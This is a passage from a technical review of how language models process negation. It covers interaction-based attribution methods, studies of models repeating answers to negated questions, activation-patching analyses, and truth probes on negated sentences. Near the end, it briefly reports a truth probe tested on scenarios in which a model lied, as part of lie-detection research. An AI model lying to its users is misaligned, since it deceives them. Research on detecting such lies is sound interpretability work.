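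The choice of index affects what a reader learns about real reviews. For one film review, *Faith-Shap* (2022) lists the interaction between "headache" and "instead" as 0.252 under its own index, 0.268 under Shapley-Taylor and 0.333 under the original index. Shapley-Taylor also gives −0.100 to the pair "a" and "I", which would be hard to explain.

Interactions also depend on the scale of the output. Suppose a model has only two candidates, "bird" and "tree", with equal logits, and each of two words raises the logit of "bird" by 2. The words do not interact on the logit scale, but the probability of "bird" goes from 0.50 to 0.88 with either word and to 0.98 with both, which gives an interaction of 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. Before interpreting an interaction as negation, a researcher should check that it does not come only from the conversion to probabilities.

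### How quickly the cost grows

To calculate these indices exactly, a researcher has to run the model on every subset of the words. Even after that, there are many more numbers to report:

| Words | Subsets | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 10 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 91 | 364 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 190 | 1,140 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 499,500 | about 166 million |

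Kalouli and colleagues' negation sentences are short, so the computation required is a poor reason to avoid calculating interactions on them. An exact calculation takes 32 runs for five tokens and 64 for six. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) explains that checking every combination is infeasible for paragraphs and long prompts.

Fumagalli and colleagues reduce the number of runs by sampling subsets and fitting a weighted regression to the outputs. They prove that the full regression's solution equals the Shapley interaction index for pairs, but for larger groups they have only a conjecture supported by numerical checks. They tested KernelSHAP-IQ on DistilBERT with film-review excerpts of 14 tokens, short enough to compute the exact answers for comparison. In one excerpt, "forget" lowered the predicted sentiment by itself, but its interaction with "never" contributed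 strongly to the positive prediction. The method has to estimate a number for every pair, so it does not scale to very long texts.

### Interactions in large language models

SPEX, a method by Kang and colleagues, scales to about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It uses an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal, to choose which words to mask. Each important interaction then leaves a recognisable pattern in the outputs, so the method can find it without checking every combination.

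To compare methods, the researchers mask random subsets of a text and measure how well the explanation predicts the model's output:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (\hat f - f)^2}{\sum (f-\bar f)^2}$$

Here $\hat f$ is the prediction and $\bar f$ is the average output. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. In the two-word example, the Shapley values predict outputs of 0, 0, −1 and −1 instead of 0, +1, 0 and −1, so *R*² is exactly 0. The best additive prediction, whose starting value can also vary, scores 0.5. Including the interaction raises the score to 1.

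The gap was smaller on real texts, where SPEX did up to 20% better than single-score methods. Its explanations can also be more specific. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from five people. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction between these two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the familiar wording of the original problem misled the model.

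SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It masks random words, trains a set of small decision trees to imitate the model's outputs, and reads the interactions from the trees. The tests included two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama and texts of up to 512 words. The explanations predicted the outputs about 15 to 25% better than a regression with one weight per word, whose accuracy stopped improving with more runs. About 200 terms gave most of the accuracy on film reviews and image captions.

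The method works well partly because important interactions usually occur alongside important effects of smaller groups of the same words. Butler and colleagues found this for more than 80% of the smaller groups they checked. Negation could be an exception. In the exclusive-or model of "not" and "bad", $f(n,b)=n+b-2nb$, each word raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the other half, so neither has an average effect. Splitting on either word first therefore doesn't improve the fit of a decision tree built one split at a time, and the tree could miss the pair. "Not good" in the earlier example is easier to find because "not" has an average effect there.

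The most recent method is ProxySHAP, which Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) present in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*. It also trains decision trees to imitate the model, but calculates the interactions from them much faster and can correct for the difference between the trees and the model. On 54 datasets, including text, images and tables, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. It can handle more than 1,000 inputs, but the correction becomes unreliable as the number of inputs or the size of the interacting groups grows. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 inputs, a range that covers most negation pairs. But their benchmarks measure average error over all interactions, so a method could do well on them and still miss the interaction between "not" and the word it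 negates.

### The case for single scores

Single scores are easier to read, since a 20-word sentence has 20 of them but 190 pairs of words. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting interactions by hand can be slow, and Fumagalli and colleagues say that the growing number of interactions needs further processing before people can use it. A short list of scores may therefore be more useful than a complete list that is too long for people to read.

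Single scores also usually take less compute, though still a significant amount for large models. Sarpong and Commey warn that integrated gradients, which needs many passes through the model, takes a prohibitive amount of compute with a trillion parameters. Methods that use second derivatives to improve single scores need more compute. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports 1,230 seconds for 1,000 examples of 2,048 tokens. Splitting the text into overlapping windows reduced this to 690 seconds, but lowered the method's faithfulness score from 0.58 to 0.54.

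Shapley values are also correct as averages. If adding "good" raises the output by 1 in one order and lowers it by 1 in the other, its average effect is 0. Fumagalli and colleagues note that, among additive approximations of a model whose scores add up to the full output, Shapley values are the best under a particular weighting of the errors.

Such averages can rank words well without describing what the words do together. Leemann and colleagues deleted words from film reviews in order of their scores and measured the effect on three models. SHAP had an average error score of 0.032, level with the best version of SLALOM and well below LIME at 0.094 and integrated gradients at 0.502. But Butler and colleagues report that when SHAP is used to predict outputs for random masks, its *R*² can fall below 0, which is worse than always guessing the average.

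A test on negation is mainly about what the words do together, and averaging over contexts with and without "not" mixes up the two cases the researcher wants to compare. The researcher already knows which words to examine, so there is no need to report every interaction. Four runs of the model, one for each combination of keeping or removing "not" and the word it negates, are enough to calculate the interaction between the two words in that sentence. The researcher can report this number next to the ordinary scores, so that a reader who sees "good: 0" also sees that "not" and "good" have a joint effect of −2.

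## Is the explanation wrong, or does the model mishandle the negation?

An attribution method can find a joint effect of "not" and "good" only if the model has one. When the explanation of a negated sentence looks wrong, either the method or the model may be at fault, and the model's answer alone is not a reliable way to tell which.

### How often do models repeat the original answer?

Yoon and colleagues asked each model questions in their original and negated forms, and counted how often a model that answered the original correctly gave the same answer to the negated form.

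| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Correct answers repeated after negation | Changed answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3-7B | 32.4% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |
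| Gemma 3-27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 97.8% |

Gemma 3-27B, an open model from Google, had the lowest rate, lower than both commercial models. However, each model was tested on a slightly different set of questions, because only those it had originally answered correctly counted. When a model changed its answer, the new answer was nearly always of the right kind, so the extra word did not simply confuse it.

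The averages combine tasks with very different results. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated 26% of its answers to questions about images in one benchmark, but 65% of its answers to reasoning questions with invented names in another.

For the six open models, Yoon and colleagues also measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the original answer. The models repeated themselves more often when they were more confident, although the strength of this link varied by model. One would expect the opposite if a model used its knowledge of the right answer to rule that answer out.

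Models also tend to give one answer more than any other to negated questions of a given type, such as "Paris" for capitals. When this most common answer was also the original answer, the models changed their answers less often in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark. Some of this could be circular, because the researchers identified the most common answers from the same outputs, and an answer can become the most common just because the model often repeats it.

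### Is "What is not the capital of Spain?" a fair question?

Hardly anyone would ask this question, so a reader might take "not" for a slip and answer "Madrid". A model trained on human writing might do the same. The repeated answer would then reflect a guess about what the questioner meant, and the model could still have processed the negation correctly.

Yoon and colleagues did not screen out unnatural questions, so their checks do not rule this out. Nobody tested people on the questions, so there is no human rate to compare with the models' rates. The link with confidence doesn't settle this either, because someone who is sure of the answer is also more likely to assume that the question contains a mistake.

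There is good evidence that recent models sometimes follow the conversational meaning of "not" instead of the literal one. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models a premise such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party" and asked about a conclusion using either "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it not correct that", or the same pair with "invalid" and "not valid". The two versions have the same literal meaning, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 78.5% of the "incorrect" or "invalid" questions correctly and only 17.5% of the "not" questions. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 78.1% to 20.8%. Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" to 23.5% of the first kind and 84.5% of the second. Hasan and colleagues point out that people often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, which makes "yes" the natural reply.

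This explanation does not directly apply to "What is not the capital of Spain?", since that question does not invite agreement. But it does suggest that a model can repeat an answer because of how the question is worded.

In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) removed most of the doubt about wording by stating in the prompt which of four formal meanings "not" had. They gave models sets of rules such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true". Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every item in the main test correctly, while three older open models scored between 31 and 74%, depending on the meaning. So Claude Sonnet 5 can handle "not" in at least some tasks, even though it repeated 40% of its answers for Yoon and colleagues. But the two tests differ in more than wording, because Bao and colleagues' rules contained everything needed for the answer and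 the models could write out their reasoning first.

Some results from Yoon and colleagues suggest that the odd question form is not the whole problem. One of their benchmarks uses unfinished statements instead of questions, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not". Claude Sonnet 5 repeated 49% of its answers there, compared with 34% on ordinary factual questions. A separate result for "by no means" would help, since that phrase is unlikely to be a typo, but the published rates average over all four negative expressions. The simplest check would be to tell the model that the negation is intentional and see how many answers it still repeats.

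Until someone does this, 40% is best read as an upper limit on how often Claude Sonnet 5 missed the negation in these questions, because a model that detects "not" but treats it as a mistake in the question gives the same answer as one that misses it. Faithful explanations of the two cases would differ.

### Accuracy and sensitivity

Zhou and colleagues separated a model's answer from its reaction to the negation. They wrote each of 162 questions in four formats, giving 648 pairs of prompts. One pair is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Using "indeed" in place of "not" avoids most of the alignment problems that an inserted word causes.

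Each pair has one set answer for the affirmative prompt, such as "frog", and one for the negated prompt, such as "dog". Let *D* be the logit of the negated prompt's answer minus the logit of the affirmative prompt's answer:

$$D(P) = \text{logit}_P(\text{dog}) - \text{logit}_P(\text{frog})$$

Accuracy on negated prompts is the share of the *N* pairs in which the right answer has the higher logit. Sensitivity to negation is the share in which the negation moves *D* in the right direction:

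$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[D(P_-^{(n)}) > 0\big]$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[D(P_-^{(n)}) > D(P_+^{(n)})\big]$$

Here $P_+$ is the affirmative prompt, $P_-$ is the negated one, and 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In the robin example, adding "not" raises *D* for "tree" against "bird" from −5 (4 − 9) to −2 (5 − 7). The pair counts towards sensitivity because −2 is greater than −5, but counts as an error for accuracy because −2 is below zero.

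The six open models in the study have about 7 to 9 billion parameters and no training as chat assistants.

| Model | Accuracy, affirmative | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% |

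Mistral 7B responded to the negation, even though its accuracy was near the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. It preferred answers like "dog" in 3.7% of the affirmative prompts and 45.2% of the negated ones, so negating the prompt reversed its preference in at least 41.5% of the pairs. When Zhou and colleagues averaged over several right and wrong answers per prompt, Mistral 7B scored 52.8% for accuracy and 97.8% for sensitivity, so the choice of answers does not explain the result.

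Sensitivity is a lenient measure, however, because it counts even tiny shifts in the right direction. It may also count shifts unrelated to negation. On affirmative prompts, *D* is usually far below zero, so any word that made the model less certain would pull *D* towards zero, and the pair would count as sensitive. Zhou and colleagues checked that randomly chosen answer tokens do not produce as large an average shift as the real ones, but random tokens do not start with such a lopsided gap. Replacing "indeed" with a neutral word such as "also" would be a better control. The experiments on the models' internal states, described below, are stronger evidence that the models process the negation.

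### What this means for the SyntaxShap test

Amara and colleagues ran their semantic alignment test on the same version of Mistral 7B. In 22 sentences, the predicted word did not reflect the negation, so they expected the negation to rank low, but SyntaxShap ranked it first in more than 80% of them.

Zhou and colleagues' results undermine that expectation. On their prompts, Mistral 7B gave the wrong answer in 54.8% of cases, but only 4.9% of pairs lacked a shift in the right direction. Even if all of those pairs had wrong answers, at least 91% of the errors came with a correct shift. A wrong next word is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored "not", and an explanation that gives "not" a high score may be faithful even when the answer is wrong.

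Whether the explanation is faithful in these 22 sentences depends partly on how the ranking treats negative scores. If "not" makes "father" less probable after "A father is not a", its SyntaxShap score is negative, and it ranks first only if the ranking uses absolute values. If the ranking keeps the sign, first place means that "not" made "father" more probable, which would not fit the pattern Zhou and colleagues found.

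The sentences also differ in where the negated word falls. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the negated word is already in the prompt, while in "A father is not a", it is the word the model has to predict. Mistral 7B could handle one kind of sentence well and the other badly. Nobody has measured its sensitivity on the 22 sentences.

### How does "not" reach the prediction?

To find out how a model uses a negation, researchers change part of its internal state and measure the effect on the output. In activation patching, they run the model on both sentences of a pair and copy some activations from one run into the other. Yoon and colleagues measured the result with *g*, the log-probability of the model's new answer minus that of its original answer:

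$$\text{shift} = \frac{g(\text{negated}) - g(\text{patched})}{g(\text{negated}) - g(\text{original})}$$

Suppose "Paris" trails "Madrid" by 4 on the original question and leads by 2 on the negated one. If patching reduces the lead to 0.5, the shift is 1.5 out of 6, or 25%. A shift of 100% would mean the patch had undone the effect of the negation on these two answers.

They patched the information that attention carries between groups of words, four layers at a time. These are the largest effects in Gemma 3-12B, from 1,540 pairs in which the model had successfully changed its answer:

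| Route | Layers | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| From "not" directly to the final position | | 1.3% |
| From "not" to "the capital of" | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| From "the capital of" to the final position | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| From other words to the final position | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| From "Spain" to the final position | 28–31 | 15.6% |

The negation apparently first affects the words that specify the kind of answer, and its effect then reaches the final position through them and other words. The percentages come from separate experiments and the routes may overlap, so they are not shares of a total.

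Other models show a similar early transfer. In *How and where does CLIP process negation?*, Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They patched activations from captions such as "There are no giraffes" into the run on the matching affirmative caption. For captions that CLIP classified correctly, patching at the position of "no" had an effect mainly up to layer 3, after which the effect moved to later positions. Zhou and colleagues found that by layer 4, a probe on the activations at the end of the negated phrase could detect with almost perfect accuracy whether the prompt contained "not". This shows that the information is present at that position, but not that the model uses it there.

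In Gemma 3-12B, negation shifts the activations at the final position in much the same direction whatever the question is about. When Yoon and colleagues subtracted the average shift, the original answer returned in up to 48.6% of cases. At the layer they tested most closely in two other models, the same step raised the share of original answers only from 19.6% to 19.7% in Llama 3.1-8B and from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B. Subtraction worked better at another layer in each of these models, but the result still makes it doubtful that the Gemma finding generalizes to other language models.

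### Construction, suppression and the shortcut

A model could avoid "frog" after "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in two ways. It could start from all animals and make the amphibians less likely, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or it could first combine "not" and "amphibian" into a representation of what the phrase covers, then use it to make suitable answers such as "dog" more likely, which they call construction.

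They found signs of both in Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral 7B. They first stopped attention at the final position from bringing in information from other words. In Llama 3.1-8B, doing this around layer 14 sharply lowered accuracy on negated prompts. They then used the logit lens to convert the output of the attention blocks in the middle layers directly into scores for the vocabulary. This output raised the score of "solid" for "not a gas" and of "America" for "not in Asia". A language model labelled the ten highest and ten lowest tokens in each layer. Its labels showed a raised token related to the negated phrase in more than 80% of prompts, and a lowered token related to the original concept in more than 30%.

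Zhou and colleagues conclude that construction plays the larger part. The counts are a rough basis for this, since one matching token among the ten from any of nine layers is enough to count as a match. Matches for construction are also easier to find, because many more words fit "not a gas" than fit "gas". The counts do not measure how much each process contributes to the answer.

They attribute the wrong answers to a competing process in the later layers, where attention makes words that commonly go with the concept more likely, such as "frog" with "amphibian". When they blocked attention to other words from a chosen layer onwards, accuracy on negated sentences rose from 50.5 to 67.8% in Llama 3.1 and from 45.2 to 65.9% in Mistral 7B. These are the best results across all starting layers, so they may be slightly optimistic. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so late attention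 cannot be the only cause.

Yoon and colleagues give a different account, in which Gemma 3-12B suppresses the original answer and promotes a default alternative of the same kind. It fails when the suppression is too weak or the default is the original answer. One attention head in layer 31 normally gives 36.3% of its attention to words such as "Spain", from which the model retrieves "Madrid". Negation reduced this to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Other heads strengthen the general category, and certain neurons promote particular candidates such as "Paris", largely regardless of which answer the model needs to avoid.

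Restoring five heads and 256 neurons to their values for the original question moved the gap 35.2% of the way back, compared with 2.2% for randomly chosen components. The researchers also strengthened the changes in cases where the model had repeated its answer. Removing what five heads retrieved from words like "Spain" reduced repetition only from 100% to 94.9%. Doubling the change in the neurons reduced it to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%. The mechanism therefore has a causal role, but strengthening it left more than half of the failures uncorrected. A further test found no evidence that these heads supported the original answer more strongly in failures than in successes, so the link with confidence remains unexplained.

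### Why the two accounts differ

The two groups disagree partly because they define suppression differently. Zhou and colleagues looked for tokens that the attention output pushes down on the negated prompt, while Yoon and colleagues compared the output on both prompts. If a head strongly raises "Madrid" for the original question and barely raises it for the negated one, Yoon and colleagues count the difference as suppression. The logit lens on the negated prompt alone would show no suppression, because the head never pushes "Madrid" down.

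The prompts also require different steps. "Amphibian" appears in the prompt, so the model can combine it with "not" before looking for an answer. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", the model would have to retrieve "Madrid" before excluding it, because the word isn't in the prompt. The model could more easily suppress the retrieval and output another city, but this method is unreliable.

Their explanations of failure may even describe the same events. Late attention that brings "Madrid" back despite the negation is consistent with both a competing shortcut and incomplete suppression. Blocking late attention on the questions that Gemma got wrong would help show whether the shortcut is a separate process. For now, it is safer to say that models use both construction and suppression than to say which one dominates.

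### A reference for grading attributions

These experiments could provide some of the known correct answers that explanation research usually lacks. The simplest reference is the total effect of the negation, measured as the change in *D* or *g* between the two sentences. An attribution method should then explain that change, rather than which word ranks first in each sentence. A good score on this test alone would not prove much, since leave-one-out matches the total effect almost by definition.

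Knowing the routes allows a more demanding test of explanation methods. A common shortcut for explaining a prediction is to look at which words the final position attends to. In Gemma 3-12B, this would miss most of the effect of "not", because the direct route accounts for a shift of only 1.3%. It could also attribute the effect to "the capital of", which only passed the information on. Quantmeyer and colleagues found a related problem in CLIP, where the heads that attended most to the negation did so equally in correct and incorrect cases. A method that changes the input and measures the output also captures indirect effects, because the change can spread along every route.

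This result does not apply to every negation pair. These models process text from left to right, so a position can only receive information from earlier ones. In "A father is not a", the only word after "not" is the final "a", so the effect of "not" has to pass directly to that position. Attention there may be quite informative. A researcher therefore needs to trace how the effect reaches the final position in sentences with the same structure as the test sentences.

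If a model combines "not" with "amphibian" before making its prediction, a faithful interaction method will probably show a strong interaction between those two words. A method that shows a much stronger interaction between "not" and "animal" is worth checking.

The hardest test uses a model's failures, where it gives the same answer to a sentence and its negation. A researcher could measure how far the negation moved *g* in each case and check whether the attribution for "not" grows with that movement. A method that always gives "not" a high score would fail, and so would one that gives it a score near zero whenever the answer stays the same.

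Such a reference needs its own controls. In the smaller Gemma 3-4B, restoring five relevant heads moved the gap by 29.5%, but restoring five random heads moved it by 12.0%. An attribution method should not get credit for matching an effect that almost any disturbance would produce. The published effects are also averages over hundreds of pairs, so they can show whether a method is right about a model's usual behaviour. Judging a single explanation requires patching the sentence it explains.

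## Do probes for truth still work on negated sentences?

An attribution for "not" is hard to grade because the researcher must first find out what the model did with the word. A probe trained to detect truth from a model's activations is easier to grade because it should accept "The city of Paris is in France" and reject "The city of Paris is not in France".

Statements about particular cities suit this test better than general ones such as "A bird is a pet", because exactly one sentence in each pair is true. The extra word in the negated sentence doesn't cause an alignment problem, since the probe usually reads the activations at a single position near the end of the sentence. But the labels are based on facts about the world, not on the model, so a probe can also fail because the model hasn't learned the fact or mishandles the negation.

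### How researchers train a truth probe

Researchers collect true and false statements, run each one through the model, and save the activation *h* at the last token in one layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, then subtract the average activation μ and fit a list of weights *w* that converts the result into a probability:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot(h-\mu)}}$$

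The probe's score is $w\cdot(h-\mu)$, and a positive score means "true". The vector *w*, which researchers call a truth direction, has one weight for each number in the activation, or 4,096 weights in Llama 3.1-8B. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) also uses a simpler version, in which *w* is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones.

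Many studies grade probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means that every true statement scores below every false one.

The last token is normally a full stop. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) explains that when paired sentences such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." end in the same token, any difference between the activations there must come from earlier positions. When Vicidomini left out the full stop, the average AUROC across six models was 0.534 before the first layer, so the measurement was partly detecting the words "star" and "planet" themselves.

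### Early probes failed on "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested a method by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that uses a small neural network as the probe. They applied it to LLaMA 30b, an early model from Meta, with training statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. Few of these statements contained a negation. The researchers then negated some of the statements about science and companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are the probes' accuracies in three late layers:

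| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, after training on negated company statements | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated company statements | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated company statements, after training on negated facts | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

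About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. When the training data contained no negations, five of the six results were below 50%.

Levinstein and Herrmann list several properties that a probe could detect instead of truth, including being true *and* containing no negation. A probe for that property would label every negated sentence false and score about 50%, so it cannot fully account for scores of 37%. A probe that ignored "not" would classify a negated sentence correctly only when it misclassified the original, or about 18% of the time. The actual probes scored between these two figures, which suggests that they often gave a negated sentence the same label as the original.

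Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that needs no truth labels. It trains the probe on negation pairs. If the probe outputs $p^+$ for the affirmative sentence and $p^-$ for the negated one, training minimises the average of

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two verdicts are opposite, and the second is small when they are confident. However, a probe that outputs 1 for every affirmative sentence and 0 for every negated one gets a perfect score of zero without detecting truth at all. The probes in this study came close to doing that. In the last layer, their average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, and their accuracy was 55.2%. (The lowest possible accuracy is 50%, because the method does not determine which verdict means "true".)

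Burns and colleagues had tried to prevent this by standardising the activations of the two groups separately. Levinstein and Herrmann did the same, but it didn't help. Standardising removes the average difference between the groups, but their probe had a hidden layer, so it could probably use subtler differences. To pass, a probe therefore has to give opposite verdicts on a negation pair and classify the true sentence as true.

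### Training on statements and their opposites

Marks and Tegmark suspected that probes were picking up features that correlate positively with truth in affirmative sentences and negatively in negated ones. One candidate is close association, as between "Beijing" and "China". Another is the probability of the text. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability the model gave it was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. For statements about the meanings of Spanish words, the correlations were 0.95 and −0.89.

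If such a feature misleads the probe, training on both kinds of sentence should help, because the feature no longer predicts the label. Marks and Tegmark trained some probes on the city statements alone and others on the city statements plus their negations. Adding the negations improved average accuracy on other datasets, largely because the probes did better on negated Spanish statements. Those statements aren't about cities, so the probes had not simply memorised facts about cities.

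Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely endings of ordinary text did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated. The activations therefore contain information about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether the model used a probe's direction by adding it to the activations of false statements and then asking the model whether the statements were true. An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-in-means direction from the city statements had an effect of 0.77, which rose to 0.85 when the training data included negations. For logistic regression, the usual way to fit *w*, the effect rose from 0.13 to 0.33.

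The direction for likely text had an effect of 0.70, even though its probe was poor at telling true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark point out that the test used affirmative Spanish statements, for which truth and probability almost coincide. A test on negated statements would better separate truth from probability.

### Why the verdicts reverse

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negated sentences with two directions in the model's activations. One is a general truth direction, which separates true from false statements in the same way whether they are affirmative or negated. Along the other, the difference between true and false statements reverses when the statements are negated.

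A small calculation shows why this would mislead a probe. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that, after subtracting the average, the activation is

$$h = t\,g + t\,p\,q$$

where *g* and *q* are perpendicular. The product *tp* is +1 whenever the sentence would be true without its "not". Both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have *tp* = +1, so *q* records that Paris and France belong together.

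In affirmative sentences, *p* is always +1 and the activation is $t(g+q)$. The difference between true and false sentences lies along *g* + *q*, so that is the direction the probe learns. In a negated sentence the activation is $t(g-q)$, and the probe's score is

$$(g+q)\cdot t(g-q) = t\,\big(|g|^2 - |q|^2\big)$$

If *g* is longer than *q*, the probe still works, although the scores are closer together. If the two have the same length, the probe cannot separate true from false. If *q* is longer, it labels every true sentence false and every false sentence true.

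For example, let *g* be (3, 0) and *q* be (0, 4):

| Sentence | *t* | *p* | Activation | Score with *g* + *q* | Score with *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (3, 4) | 25 | 9 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | (−3, −4) | −25 | −9 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | (3, −4) | −7 | 9 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−3, 4) | 7 | −9 |

The probe trained on the first two sentences gets the other two wrong. If the training data contains all four, the true sentences average (3, 0), because the 4 and −4 cancel, and the false ones average (−3, 0). The difference between the two averages lies along *g*, which classifies all four sentences correctly.

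The cancellation is complete only if affirmative and negated sentences are equally common. If a share *a* of the sentences is affirmative, a difference-in-means probe learns $g + (2a-1)\,q$. In this example, the reversal disappears only if at least 22% of the training sentences are negated. Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated company statements to about 16,000 mostly affirmative statements, a share of about 3%. Their neural network need not follow this formula, but the shortage of negations may be one reason the extra training helped so little.

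Measurements on a real model match the calculation well. Vicidomini wrote each fact in the same four forms and ran them through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. A direction fitted to affirmative sentences had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated sentences. The cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences was −0.415. In the simplified model, this cosine equals

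$$\frac{|g|^2-|q|^2}{|g|^2+|q|^2}$$

so *q* would be about 1.6 times as long as *g*.

The calculation also predicts which direction an unsupervised method should find in mixed data. The differences between true and false activations are proportional to *g* + *q* for affirmative pairs and *g* − *q* for negated ones, so they are spread out most along the longer of *g* and *q*. Vicidomini computed this direction of greatest spread without using labels for which pairs were negated. It had a cosine of 0.959 with *q* and 0.157 with *g*.

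Real activations also have a part that depends on polarity alone. It moves the scores of all negated sentences up or down together. This leaves their AUROC unchanged, but can ruin the accuracy if they all end up on the same side of zero. The classifier that Bürger and colleagues built, called TTPD, corrects for this. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, set out its steps:

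1. Subtract the average activation.
2. Fit a truth direction to the truth labels.
3. Fit a separate direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated sentences.
4. Reduce each activation to its positions along these two directions.
5. Combine the two numbers into a verdict.

*Truth is Universal* reports that TTPD is 94% accurate on simple statements. On 52 scenarios in which a model itself lied, an early version was right 95% of the time, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. The conference presentation by Bürger and colleagues gives 93.8% for the lies.

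The important finding is that a *g* learned from some topics also works on others. Writing the activations in terms of *g* and *q* is not much of a discovery by itself, because any four group averages can be split into an overall average, a part that depends on truth, a part that depends on polarity and a part that depends on both. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger acknowledges that *g* could still be a combination of several features instead of one basic feature, and says more tests on unfamiliar kinds of text are needed.

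### The verdict depends on the layer

Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 on, the probes were almost perfect on other affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, but those in the middle layers classified the statements well.

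They also measured how much of the difference between true and false activations lay along each direction. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction *q* accounted for about 38% and the general direction *g* for about 10%. At layer 12, both accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 *g* accounted for more than *q*. If these shares are roughly proportional to the squared lengths of *q* and *g*, the calculation predicts the observed change from reversed classifications in earlier layers to correct ones in later layers.

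Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the truth directions for affirmative and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. Bürger and colleagues had analysed layer 12, where *g* and *q* are about equally strong. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional structure as a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal feature of how models represent truth.

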